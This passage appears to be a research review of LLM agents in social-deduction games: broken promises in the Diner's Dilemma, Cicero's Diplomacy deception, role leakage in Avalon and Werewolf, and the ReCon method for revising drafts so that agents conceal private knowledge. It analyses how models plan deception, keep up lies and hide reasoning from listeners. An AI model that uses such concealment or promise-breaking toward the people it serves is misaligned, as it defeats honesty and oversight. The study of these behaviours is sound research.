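In the Diner's Dilemma, one of the games, the players split a restaurant bill equally. Each player gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time in this game, and in more than 90% of those cases it had already written the deviation in its private plan. A typical plan would be to announce the cheap meal and order the expensive one.

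No model was consistently honest or deceptive. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but it did so 61.9% of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. GPT-5.2 also broke its word in the Volunteer's Dilemma, but it had predicted only 4.5% of these deviations in its plan.

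Shi and colleagues call the remaining deviations impulsive, but some may have been sensible. An agent that plans to volunteer can avoid the cost of volunteering if it then hears others offer. The prompt includes a question about how agents will react to the announcements, but the comparison uses only the single action each agent said it intended. A plan to volunteer unless somebody else does would therefore look like an honest announcement followed by an impulsive change.

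The comparison also treats some possible slips as planned deception, because it checks the announcement against the intended action rather than against what the agent planned to announce. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. These false announcements did not exploit anyone. Five Llama agents playing together earned an average of 2.99 each, close to the 3.00 they would have earned if everyone had always ordered the cheap meal, while five GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00.

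*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of single-round games, warns that an overall lying rate hides this kind of difference. An agent that breaks its word in a way that benefits everyone poses a different risk from one that exploits others' cooperation.

A plan written in advance is better evidence than a label given afterwards, because the agent cannot use it to excuse a statement it has already made. It is still a self-report, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The software shows each agent its plan again before the announcement and before the final action, which probably makes agents more likely to carry out their plans.

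Agents can start announcing their choices honestly without changing what they choose. When one Claude agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT-5.2 agents, both models at first announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced the expensive meal. Their average trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, though they ordered the same meal and earned the same 2.00 throughout.

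The effect of a false announcement depends on the listener. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when others announced that they would, while Claude and GPT-5.2 did not follow announcements in this way. When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents and announced first, it averaged 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. An agent planning a lie would therefore need to know which kind of listener it faces.

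Models keep their word more often in some elimination games. *SocialGym* (2026) reports that when a model publicly calls for a vote against a particular player, its own next vote is against that player 83% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When weak models depart from their calls, they vote for players nobody named. Strong models switch to another player's proposal when their own loses support. This looks more like a change of plan than a slip, but it remains an interpretation of their behaviour without a record of their private plans.

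The same study measures how often models kept their promises to vote together. GPT-5-mini kept 92% of 319 such promises, and Gemma 3 4B kept 59% of 137. Another language model identified the promises, so these rates also depend on its accuracy.

### How a plan gets lost before the agent speaks

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) studies *Secret Hitler*, where an agent has to keep up a lie for many rounds. Its five-player games have three Liberals, one Fascist and Hitler, who belongs to the Fascist side. The two Fascist players know each other's roles. Each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the president draws three policy cards, discards one and passes the other two to the chancellor, who enacts one. The Fascists win by enacting six Fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor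 after the third Fascist policy. The Liberals win by enacting five Liberal policies or by killing Hitler.

Bauer's software can ask the model to reason step by step before a game action, but the model writes its chat messages without that step. A message can therefore depend on a plan that the agent made for an earlier action and must retrieve from its notes.

The standard prompt contains only the last 1,000 characters of the agent's private thoughts, the last 100 entries of the public game log and some recent chat. An older plan can drop out of the prompt before the agent acts on it. If an older claim drops out, the agent may contradict it. For example, a Werewolf may claim to be the Doctor and later have no record of that claim. Bauer did not measure how often this happened. A separate list of the agent's own claims would prevent this loss if the agent consulted it before speaking.

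Writing the message directly after the plan does not always make the message follow the plan. Bauer's appendix includes two messages that came directly after private reasoning. In one game, DeepSeek's R1 Distill 70B played Eve, a Fascist whose ally Bob was Hitler. Eve privately planned to act like a Liberal and stress stability, but its public message began "I'm glad we enacted a Fascist policy" and praised Bob. The message departed from the plan, though it matched Eve's beliefs better than a good lie would have.

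In the other game, Qwen 3 32B played Bob, who was Hitler, and drafted a harmless appeal for stability. It then added a public note explaining that Bob was masking his true intent. The message also contained a smaller error. It called Alice "President Alice", as the draft in Bob's reasoning had. A few sentences before the draft, the same reasoning had correctly stated that Bob was president and had chosen Alice as chancellor, so neither a missing record nor a separate speaking step explains this mistake.

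Bauer suspects that deception is also harder for these models because developers train them to be helpful, honest and agreeable. If he is right, an agent could hold an accurate belief and a sound plan and still write a polite or candid message. His evidence includes votes on proposed governments, where Gemma 3 12B voted yes 94.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for experienced human players.

This evidence is indirect because Bauer does not compare the votes with what the agents believed about the candidates, so a yes vote may reflect poor judgement instead of politeness. The larger Gemma 3 27B voted yes only 54.9% of the time, close to the human rate, while the other three models voted yes between 63.5% and 69.1% of the time. If training makes models agreeable, the effect varies greatly even within one family.

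The win rates offer little support either. Models won 79.5–97.0% of their games as Hitler but only 24.1–59.3% as the ordinary Fascist. Bauer says this is because Hitler can win by behaving like an agreeable Liberal, while a Fascist has to manipulate others more actively. However, the four opponents in these games were programs that adjusted their trust based on what players did, such as which policies they enacted. By Bauer's description, nothing a model said in chat would have changed that trust. The win rates therefore reflect votes and policy choices much more than the quality of the lies.

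Bauer also had Llama 3.3 70B guess each hidden player's role after every round. All the models became easier to identify as the game went on, and the reasoning models hid their roles less well than Llama. The guesser saw actions as well as messages, so a player could reveal its role by enacting a suspicious policy even if its lies were convincing. A guess of "unknown" also counted as successful deception, which favours players in the early rounds, when the guesser has little evidence.

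### Cicero's link between plans and messages

An earlier system, Meta's Cicero (2022), addressed this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate privately and then reveal their moves at the same time. A planning program chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was addressing, and a language model wrote a message based on those moves. Filters then checked each draft before it was sent and rejected any that made no sense or contradicted the intended moves.

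Meta described Cicero as largely honest, but Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2024). In one example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England it would defend England if anyone moved there, and told Germany that England believed the promise.

Checking a draft message against the current plan cannot guarantee that an agent will keep its promises. Cicero replanned as the conversation continued, so a promise could fit the plan when sent and conflict with it a few messages later. A change of plan does not easily explain the North Sea case, however, because Cicero made its agreement with Germany before it reassured England. To detect that deception, the software would have had to compare what Cicero told England with what it had already told Germany.

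## Why do agents give away their own role while reasoning about others?

Role leakage can also occur when an agent's messages follow its beliefs too closely, and an accurate record of the other players makes leakage more likely. In Avalon, for example, Merlin's record identifies both evil players with certainty. No Loyal Servant could have such a record, so anything Merlin says or does because of it may help the Assassin find him.

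### Three kinds of leak

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting LLM Agents with Recursive Contemplation for Effective Deception Handling*, give examples from Avalon agents that reason step by step before speaking. Together with a case from Bauer's games of Secret Hitler, they illustrate three kinds of leak:

- The agent states its role. One Merlin, worried about a player from a failed quest, began a public remark with "As Merlin, my instincts hint toward them".
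- The agent passes its private reasoning into the public message. Bauer's Qwen 3 32B did this when it publicly explained that its character was masking his true intent.
- The agent shows knowledge that only its role could have. Another Merlin told the group that players 1 and 6 had been quiet and that everyone should keep this in mind. Player 1 was the Assassin and player 6 was Morgana.

The kinds can overlap, since private reasoning often mentions the role, but they need different fixes. An output filter, which Gao and colleagues' Werewolf software also has, can search a message for phrases such as "as Merlin". It would not flag the remark about players 1 and 6, because any player could have said the same words.

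An agent's behaviour can also reveal what it knows. Xu and colleagues point out that if Werewolves always defend an accused partner and copy that partner's votes, the other players can identify them from the pattern. One of their Werewolf agents avoided a similar mistake when the other players were calling for unity. It reasoned that an open accusation could make it a target, so it didn't vote, giving up a chance to remove an opponent in order to look innocent. An agent with perfect belief-action consistency would soon reveal its role because it would act on its secret knowledge at every opportunity.

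### What a leak costs

In seven-player Werewolf, player 4 is a Villager and knows that two of the six other players are Werewolves. Before anyone speaks, each of them has a 1/3 chance of being one, which is odds of 1:2. Suppose player 3 then makes a slip that is eight times likelier from a Werewolf than from anyone else. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by eight:

1:2 × 8 = 8:2 = 4:1, or a probability of 0.8

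The six probabilities must still add up to two, so the probability for each of the other five players falls from 0.33 to 0.24. One of these five is player 3's partner, who now looks slightly more innocent. A milder slip, only twice as likely from a Werewolf as from a non-Werewolf, would raise player 3's probability to 0.5.

How damaging a slip is also depends on what the listener already knows. Suppose player 3 makes the earlier remark about player 0's luck, which gives away knowledge that only the Werewolves and the Doctor have. If a Werewolf and a Doctor are equally likely to let this slip, player 4 should give player 3 a 2/3 chance of being a Werewolf, because there are two Werewolves and one Doctor. But the real Doctor knows that player 3 is not the Doctor, so unless player 3 was guessing, the Doctor can be certain that player 3 is a Werewolf.

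In Avalon, the most dangerous listener is the Assassin, who knows Morgana and therefore has four candidates for Merlin, each with a probability of 0.25. Suppose Merlin always singles out the two evil players, as in the remark about players 1 and 6. A Loyal Servant who picked two of the five other players at random would name the same pair one time in ten. Percival knows that one of two particular players is Morgana, so he would find the pair one time in six. After hearing the remark, the Assassin should give its speaker this probability of being Merlin:

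1 / (1 + 1/10 + 1/10 + 1/6) ≈ 0.73

This remark nearly triples the chance that the Assassin's final guess turns a defeat into a victory. Merlin can reduce the danger by naming the pair less often. If he named them only 30% of the time, the remark would raise the Assassin's probability to 0.45, but he would help his team less.

An agent that gives away its own role may also expose another player's. At the same point in that game, Wang and colleagues had an agent speak as Percival. It mentioned a hint it had received and said that players 2 and 6 "might be Merlin or Morgana". Anyone who believed the hint was real could identify the speaker as Percival. The Assassin, who already knew that player 6 was Morgana, could also conclude that player 2 was Merlin.

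A leak does harm only if another player notices it. In another of the Avalon examples, Morgana proposed a team of herself and Merlin. Wang and colleagues say that a skilled human playing Percival would quickly identify the proposer as Morgana, because Merlin would never choose a teammate he knew to be evil. The agent playing Percival replied that it could not tell which of the two was Morgana. A cautious Merlin might in fact sometimes choose an evil teammate to look ignorant, but even if he did so a fifth as often as Morgana proposed such teams, Percival should have been 83% sure that the proposer was Morgana.

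### Thinking as a Werewolf and speaking as a Villager

Xu and colleagues list the unintentional disclosure of a hidden role among their agents' failures. In a single reply, the language model must first reason as a Werewolf and then speak as someone who is not one. They suggest that this mismatch can confuse the model, so that its reasoning as a Werewolf appears in what it tells the other players.

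This explanation fits how language models work. A model generates each token of its reply based on the text before it, and when it starts the public statement, it has just written several sentences from a Werewolf's point of view. The software uses the labels "reasoning" and "statement" to select which part to publish, but the reasoning stays in the model's context. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to compare how often the model leaks its role when it writes the reasoning and statement in one reply and when it writes them in two.

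The agents also contradict their own lies. The Werewolf in the earlier example forgets by the second day that it claimed to be the Doctor. A listener who remembers the first claim has good reason to suspect the agent's real role, even though the contradiction does not state it.

The design of the agent's record may contribute to these contradictions. After each round of deductions about other players, the software deletes any statement that the model did not cite as evidence. An agent's own claim to be the Doctor isn't evidence of the other players' roles, so the model has little reason to cite it. Xu and colleagues describe no exception for the agent's own claims. The software could therefore delete information the agent needs to protect its own role, even if the record remains useful for deducing the others'.

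Their repair changes how the agent chooses what to say. The language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, first updates its guesses about everyone's role. It then writes three possible statements, one at a time, and is prompted to use a different strategy for each. A separate, much smaller network then picks one.

Xu and colleagues train only this smaller network, by reinforcement learning. It plays with and against itself, its earlier versions and six language-model agents with fixed styles, such as a quiet follower or an aggressive accuser. A win adds 100 points and a loss subtracts 100, with smaller rewards during the game. The Werewolves lose 5 points when the other players vote one of them out, so the network can learn to avoid statements that tend to get them voted out.

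Having several drafts should help, but less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If each draft independently had a 10% chance of leaking the role, all three would leak only once in a thousand times. Because the drafts come from the same model with the same record, they are likely to share mistakes. The network must also select a safe draft. For each draft, Xu and colleagues give it a single list of numbers summarising the private reasoning and public statement together. The reasoning in a safe draft will often mention being a Werewolf, which may be hard for the network to distinguish from an admission in the public statement.

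Xu and colleagues say that this method "significantly reduced" disclosures and also made contradictions less of a problem, but they give no rate for either. The closest measurement is an experiment in which the language model wrote only one statement, while the trained network still chose night actions and votes. The agent then won 66% of its games as a Werewolf (±5 percentage points), compared with 70% (±3) for the full system, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either more persuasive lies or fewer leaks could explain it.

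They also propose an untested fix, which is to generate the Werewolf's reasoning and its public statement in two separate calls to the language model. How well this works would depend on what the second call receives. If it receives the complete reasoning, the Werewolf's role is still in the prompt when the model writes the statement. It would be safer to pass on only a short instruction, such as "claim to be the Doctor and say you protected player 0", along with the agent's earlier public claims. The model could not then reveal that it is a Werewolf, because its prompt would not contain that information.

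### How ReCon checks a draft

ReCon, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a check between the draft and the public message. They designed it partly because agents that reasoned step by step were exposing private information. Each time an agent speaks, it goes through these steps:

| Step | Formula | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Role guesses | G′ ~ Guess(H, I, G) | A new guess at each player's role, which replaces the old one |
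| Private thought | T ~ Think(H, I, G′) | An analysis that the other players do not see |
| Draft speech | S ~ Speak(T, G′, H, I) | A first version of the message |
| Imagined reactions | O ~ React(S, I, H) | How players in each role might interpret the draft |
| Revision | T′, S′ ~ Refine(T, S, H, O, I) | A new private thought and a new message |
| Publication | H ← H ∪ {S′} | The new message joins the public discussion |

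H is the discussion so far, I is the private information that comes with the agent's role, and G is its previous set of role guesses. The sign ~ means that the language model generates the item on the left from the items in brackets. (The original formulas also include the prompt for each step and use different names for some of the functions.)

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent playing Merlin first wrote, "As Merlin, I caution against including Player 3, who is Morgana". In its revised message, the agent appealed to intuition and recommended keeping a team that had already succeeded. The revision replaced a private reason with one any player could give. In another example, the agent justified its suspicion of a player by pointing to a failed quest, which everyone had seen.

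ReCon separates private and public text less fully than its formulas suggest. Under the published prompts, the agent writes its private thought and draft speech in one response, and it also revises both together. It therefore still faces the problem that Xu and colleagues describe, although it gets a second chance to remove a leak. The published prompts are shortened versions, and the revision prompt includes the line "Keep role hint in public dialogue". Taken literally, this instruction is the opposite of what the method is for, but it may be an error from the shortening.

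The model that predicts how others will read the draft also receives the speaker's private information. This helps it look for hints, but it has to judge what a listener without that information would conclude. It might rate a hint as obvious when nobody else would notice it, or miss one because it already has the answer. A stricter test would give the draft and the public discussion to a separate model, without the speaker's role, and have it guess that role. Bauer used a similar guesser in Secret Hitler to score players after each round, but not to correct their messages.

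When the model considers how Merlin, Percival, the Loyal Servants, Morgana and the Assassin might each react to the message, it is also not given the agent's latest guesses about who holds these roles. A Loyal Servant who strongly suspects that player 5 is the Assassin therefore cannot directly use that suspicion when checking its draft.

### Did ReCon improve concealment?

To measure concealment, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT play 20 games and collected every prompt given to players on the good side. They generated four answers to each, more than 2,300 in total, using full ReCon, ReCon without the private-thought stage, ReCon without the revision stage, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on six criteria, including how much the speaker might inadvertently expose.

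On all six criteria, GPT-4 preferred full ReCon to ordinary step-by-step reasoning, to a version without the role guesses, and to a version without the imagined reactions. Wang and colleagues show the sizes of these preferences only in a chart.

The results were different when a whole stage was missing. Without the revision stage, adding role guesses made concealment worse, although it improved performance on nearly all the other criteria. Without the private-thought stage, adding imagined reactions had the same effect. Thinking about the other players could therefore make an agent more likely to expose itself.

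A plausible reason is that each of these steps produces more text about hidden roles. Role guesses put statements such as "player 3 is Morgana" in the prompt just before the agent speaks, and without revision, any that get into the message stay there. An analysis of how others might unmask the speaker also discusses the speaker's secret, and an agent with no private place to work through it may include some of it in its speech. Wang and colleagues conclude that the steps need to work together to hide private information, but they did not test why. They also report no significance test for the drop in concealment.

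These scores are weak evidence about agents that have to lie about which side they are on, because the test included no answers from Morgana or the Assassin, whose position is closer to a Werewolf's. It covered only the good side, where Merlin and Percival have something to hide but the two Loyal Servants have no special knowledge.

GPT-4 may also have been a biased judge. In Wang and colleagues' games, GPT-3.5 wrote ReCon's first thoughts and drafts, GPT-4 revised them, and GPT-3.5 did the ordinary step-by-step reasoning. If the concealment test used the same arrangement, GPT-4 was comparing messages it had revised with messages from a weaker model. It might rate its own style higher, and a stronger model might also hide secrets better without any special method.

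Wang and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements with 12 people who knew Avalon. Each person read 18 pairs of speeches with GPT-4's verdicts, and they fully or mostly agreed with it on 158 of the 216 pairs (73%). Seeing the verdicts before giving their own opinion may have encouraged them to agree. They also gave a single answer for all six criteria, so someone could mostly agree with GPT-4 while rejecting its verdict on concealment.

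An example that Wang and colleagues offer as successful concealment shows how difficult the judgement can be. In the game where players 1 and 6 were evil, player 4 had proposed a team of players 1, 2, 4 and 5. Merlin, using ReCon, recommended a "revised" team of the same four players. Wang and colleagues think Merlin deliberately included the Assassin to avoid looking too well informed, but he may have lost track of the proposal. Either way, the message hid his knowledge but endorsed a team on which the Assassin could sabotage the quest.

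Win rates provide separate evidence, although they do not measure leaks. When ReCon played the good side against evil players using ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it won 83.3% of its games. Good players using step-by-step reasoning won 15.0% with GPT-3.5 and 40.0% with GPT-4. The stronger model therefore explains part of ReCon's advantage, but probably not all of it.

The revision stage seemed most useful to the evil side, which has the most to hide. When playing evil, full ReCon did significantly better than step-by-step reasoning (p = 0.002), but ReCon without revision did not (p = 0.55). This fits the idea that a deceiving agent benefits from checking its message. But removing the revision stage also removed GPT-4 from the agent, so the loss could come from using a weaker model.

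Wang and colleagues argue that ReCon helps players who detect deception more than players who deceive, based on games in which both sides used the same method. When both sides used step-by-step reasoning, good won 15.0% of games and evil won 85.0%. When both used ReCon, the reported figures are 19.4% and 70.6%. These add up to only 90%, although every game of Avalon has a winner, and the 2024 version repeats them without explanation. The 19.4% may be a misprint for 29.4%. Wang and colleagues ran about 20 games for each comparison, and no number of games close to 20 can produce 19.4%, but 5 wins for good and 12 for evil in 17 games would give 29.4% and 70.6%.

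The argument would still fail with the correct figure. If good players using ReCon win 83.3% of games against evil players without it, the evil players win 16.7%. When the evil players use ReCon too, they win 70.6%. The method therefore appears to help deceivers a great deal.

Xu and colleagues later adapted ReCon to Werewolf and tested it against their own full agent. ReCon won 61% of its games as the Werewolves, while an agent that reasoned and spoke without a separate record of roles won 54%. But a reduced version of their agent, which kept the role record and had no revision stage, also won 61%. Even if checking the draft prevented leaks in these games, it did not lead to more wins than keeping a role record without revision.

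### Naming a secret that the group shares

Some secrets belong to a whole team. In The Chameleon, everyone except the Chameleon knows a secret word. The players discuss each other's clues before they vote, and under the standard rules a Chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the word. Spyfall is similar, but the secret is a location that everyone except the Spy knows. The informed players, called Citizens in The Chameleon and Non-Spies in Spyfall, have to prove that they know the secret without giving it away.

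*SocialGym* (August 2026) measures how often ten models reveal secrets they should hide. The models range from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini and do not include the strongest available in 2026. In The Chameleon, five of the ten gave the secret word itself as a clue. Qwen3-1.7B did so in every game, and in one game all four of its Citizens gave the secret word, "sleet", as their clue. In Spyfall, six of the models named the location outright in 19% to 82% of their games as Non-Spies.

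GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as a clue, but GPT-5-mini said it during the discussion in 70% of its games and GPT-4o in 96%. In one game, GPT-5-mini's Citizens gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout". One of them then explained that these "all point to rugby", which was the secret word.

This mistake comes from reasoning about the other players. To explain why somebody seems suspicious, a Citizen compares that player's clue with the secret word. The comparison is good evidence, but stating it in full reveals the word to the Chameleon. Merlin has a similar problem when he accuses an evil player, because he must not state his real reason. Both need a reason that others could accept from public evidence. For example, a Citizen could say that a clue was vague or came after several similar ones, without saying which word it failed to fit.

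When someone had named the word, a caught Chameleon guessed it in 63% of games, compared with 15% when nobody had. Chameleons still failed to give the right word in 37% of the games in which someone had said it. Naming the word may not explain the whole difference, since easy clues could both make players more likely to name the word and help the Chameleon guess it. For example, "scrum" and "lineout" would give rugby away to many listeners even if nobody said it.

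The prompts may have made these leaks more common. Citizens can tell from the rules and the Chameleon's messages that it takes part in the discussion, but nothing warns them that it can also read what they write. A model that keeps the word out of its clues has some idea that the word should be hidden, but it may still treat the discussion as a conversation among allies. Adding a one-sentence warning to the prompt would show how much of the problem comes from this misunderstanding.

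Other results suggest that keeping a secret depends on tracking what other people know. Across the ten models, those that kept the word out of their clues in The Chameleon tended to do well on FANToM, a test of what the participants in a conversation know and believe (rank correlation 0.85). For keeping the location secret in Spyfall, the correlation with FANToM was 0.91. The correlations with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning were much lower, between 0.34 and 0.51. However, ten models are a small sample, and the Chameleon measure leaves out the discussion, where the two strongest models gave the word away in most of their games.

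None of these rates measures how often an agent reveals its own role. A Citizen that names the secret word proves that it is a Citizen, which protects it from suspicion but harms its team. The equivalent of a Werewolf exposing itself would be a Chameleon admitting that it does not know the word. Agents may reveal the word and their own role for the same reason, because they lose track of what their listeners know. But a model could hide its role well and still reveal a word that it thinks everyone in the conversation already knows.

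## How much is gained by reasoning about what others think one thinks?

With a second-order belief, player 3 can predict how player 1 will act if player 1 thinks the Werewolves have identified it as the Seer. Player 3 could then ask what player 1 expects player 3 to do in response, and so on. Each step adds entries to the record and another chance of a mistake.

### The cost of each extra order

In seven-player Werewolf, an agent's complete record has 6 entries about the other players' roles. Each of those players also has beliefs about six others, including the agent, which adds 36 first-order entries and 216 second-order ones. The language model has to write all of these entries, update them after each speech and read them before it acts.

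Errors also accumulate. If an agent gets each step of a nested belief right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets two steps in a row right 64% of the time and three in a row 51% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because a real agent's errors would not be independent. A wrong belief about player 1's role would affect everything the agent infers about player 1's beliefs.

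### The case for stopping at second order

In *How Much Does it Help to Know What she Knows you Know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated agents with different orders of theory of mind in four competitive games. First-order and second-order agents clearly beat opponents that reasoned at lower orders, but third-order reasoning added much less. Their *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014) also found diminishing returns above second order in a trading game. In both studies, the agents were programs that did not talk to each other.

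Studies of people suggest stopping even earlier. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, by Camerer, Ho and Chong, describes a model in which step-0 players choose at random and a player at step k makes the best reply to a mixture of players at all lower steps. Each player above step 0 therefore assumes that the others have thought less far. An average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many games.

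Suppose that players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 80% of the average wins. Step-0 players average 50, so a step-1 player chooses 40. If the steps follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, a step-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% at step 1. It expects an average of 44 and chooses 35. (A level-2 player would assume that everybody else was at level 1 and choose 32.)

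Like a level-1 player, a step-1 player needs no first-order beliefs. First-order beliefs begin at step 2 and second-order beliefs at step 3. If people average 1.5 steps, only 19% of them would reach step 3, so an agent playing against people would seldom meet one who forms second-order beliefs.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites earlier guessing games in which reasoning models reached about three steps of reasoning, compared with fewer than two for people. A limit based on human players could therefore be too low for games among such models.

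### Why can a deeper model lose?

Suppose player 1 has revealed that it is the Seer, and player 3, a Werewolf, must choose between attacking player 1 and player 5 tonight. The Doctor expects an attack on player 1 and protects that player, so player 3 should attack player 5. But player 3 may overestimate the Doctor's reasoning by one step. It then expects the Doctor to foresee the switch and protect player 5, so it attacks player 1 and fails. A Werewolf that had never thought about the Doctor would also have attacked player 1.

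How much this error costs depends on the game. Zhang and Sarkar's four games make the cost easy to calculate:

- In a modified version of the 11–20 game, two players each pick a whole number from 50 to 70 and earn that amount. A player gets 24 more for being exactly 2 below the opponent, or 8 more for being exactly 1 below.
- In the all-pay auction, two players bid from 0 to 10 and both pay their bids. The higher bidder wins 12, and each player gets 6 if they tie.
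- In the Nash demand game, two players each demand from 1 to 20. Both get what they asked for if the demands add up to 20 or less. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing, as do equal demands.
- In the ring game, five players sit in a circle, pick from 1 to 20 and earn that amount. A player gets 10 more for being exactly 3 below its left neighbour and 3 more for being exactly 7 above its right neighbour.

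The table shows what a player would earn against level-1 opponents.

| Game | Opponent's move | Best reply | One step too deep | Level-0 move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 68 | 66, earns 90 | 64, earns 64 | 70, earns 70 |
| All-pay auction | 1 | 2, earns 10 | 3, earns 9 | 0, earns 0 |
| Nash demand | 19 | 18, earns 14.4 | 17, earns 13.6 | 20, earns 0 |
| Ring | 17 | 14, earns 24 | 11, earns 11 | 20, earns 20 |

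In the modified 11–20 game and the ring game, reasoning one step too deep is worse than ignoring the opponent. In the other two games, it does little harm. Hidden-role games include choices of both kinds. A Werewolf that misjudges the Doctor's reasoning and attacks the protected player wastes its attack, whereas one that prepares for a suspicion nobody holds may only sound a little cautious.

### K-Level Reasoning

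*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) turns this recursion into a procedure for language models. A number, k, sets its depth. At k = 1, the model chooses a move from the state of the game and the public history, without predicting anyone else's move. At k = 2, the software opens a separate session for each opponent, shows the model that opponent's public history and asks it to predict the opponent's move, assuming the opponent reasons at k = 1. The model then chooses its own move with these predictions in the prompt. At k = 3, each simulated opponent first predicts everyone else's moves in the same way.

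The numbering makes the method look deeper than it is. k = 1 involves no prediction, so k = 2 corresponds to level 1 and k = 3 to level 2. At k = 3, the agent predicts what its opponents expect others to do, which is a first-order belief.

GPT-4 used the method in two five-player games, playing each one ten times against each kind of opponent, for up to ten rounds at a time. In one, players tried to guess 80% of the average guess. In the other, they bid for water each day to survive a drought. At k = 2, GPT-4 won 65% of the guessing rounds on average, compared with 40% when it had to predict its opponents' moves within a single prompt. In the drought game, it survived for 9.0 days with the method and 6.2 with the single prompt.

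Both methods predict the opponents' moves and reply to them, so these gains do not come from deeper recursion. K-Level Reasoning differs mainly in simulating each opponent in a fresh session. That may help because the prompt then contains only what matters for that opponent and leaves out the model's own plans.

The comparison between k = 2 and k = 3 does test depth:

| Opponents | Measure | k = 2 | k = 3 |
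|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | Guessing rounds won | 82% | 77% |
| GPT-4 at k = 2 | Guessing rounds won | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | Days survived | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4 at k = 2 | Days survived | 6.8 | 8.3 |

The extra step helped only against opponents that predicted others, which fits the theory. But differences of 5 and 8 percentage points over about 100 rounds could easily be chance. The improvement in survival is larger, but it comes from just ten games.

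Zhang and colleagues also estimate strategic depth from the average first guess, using the formula log(guess / 50) / log(0.8). GPT-4 scored 0.25 with a plain prompt, 1.18 at k = 2 and 1.89 at k = 3. Estimates for people range from 0.87 in a laboratory to 2.63 for game theorists. These scores show that the procedure produces roughly the intended depth, but not that reasoning to that depth wins games.

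At k = 2, the method used about 125,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) to play a guessing game, compared with 32,000 for prediction in a single prompt and 15,000 for a plain prompt. A method that had the model criticise and revise its own answers used 152,000 tokens but won only 37% of rounds, so using more tokens did not guarantee a better result.

These figures are for k = 2. As written, the recursive algorithm makes 5 calls per decision with five players at k = 2, and 21 at k = 3. With seven players, it makes 7 and 43. Storing repeated predictions would reduce the 43 calls to 14, since every player makes the same prediction of player 1 when the algorithm simulates each player from public history. This would not work in Werewolf when players have private information, because the Seer may expect something different from player 3 than a Villager does.

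Depth also helps less when opponents are hard to predict. In another guessing test, GPT-4 at k = 2 won 75% of rounds against programs that repeated the previous round's target number. When the programs added some random variation to the target, GPT-4 won 18%, about the same as with several simpler prompts.

### When the model knows the opponent's level

K-Level Reasoning sets how deeply the model reasons, but an agent in a real game has to decide this for itself. Zhang and Sarkar separate the problem of working out an opponent's level from the problem of responding to it. In one condition they tell the model the level, and in the other they show it 30 of the opponent's past moves, from which it has to infer the level.

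In their games, each level up to the greatest depth tested must have a different move in the sequence of best replies. Many familiar games don't meet this condition. For example, suppose two people divide a pool of items and both want as much as possible. If the level-0 player claims one bundle, the level-1 player claims everything else, and the level-2 player claims the first bundle again, so an observer cannot tell level 0 from level 2. The Werewolf's choice between players 1 and 5 has the same problem.

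Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro played each game against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so they had to play at levels 1 to 10. Each model faced each situation 20 times. Zhang and Sarkar excluded the deepest ring trials from the scores because the sequence returns to its starting number at that depth.

When told the level, three of the models made exactly the right move in 71–93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in only 41–54%, but it was within one level in at least 91%. Above level 4, it usually stopped one step short. Zhang and Sarkar checked the sequences of moves it wrote while reasoning and found that the individual steps were mostly correct but the sequences were too short.

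The prompt's wording may explain part of Sonnet's problem. The prompt describes in words how opponents at levels 0 to 3 think, but from level 4 upwards it gives a number instead. A model told that its opponent is "Level 5" could mistakenly play level 5 instead of level 6. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of wording and depth.

In three of the games, a model can also find the right move without much recursion. The sequence in the modified 11–20 game is 70, 68, 66 and so on, and a model that notices the pattern can calculate the tenth number directly. This shortcut doesn't work in the ring game because its sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. Qwen and DeepSeek were still right 86–87% of the time, which is good evidence that they can work through long chains of best replies when they know where to stop.

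### When it has to infer the level

Accuracy fell sharply in two games when the models had only the opponent's past moves. The table uses the setting with the least random variation in those moves. Its last column gives the calculated score of a player that knows how often the opponent makes each move and chooses the reply with the highest expected payoff.

| Game | Models told the level | Models inferring it | Player that maximises expected payoff |
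|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% | About 80% |
| Ring | 41–87% | 55–66% | About 44% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% | About 10% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | Almost 0% |

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that the models find it much harder to infer an opponent's level from its play than to reason from a known level. The last column suggests another explanation. They count a move as correct only if it is the best reply to the opponent's most likely move, but because the opponent's moves vary, that reply is often not the one that earns the most.

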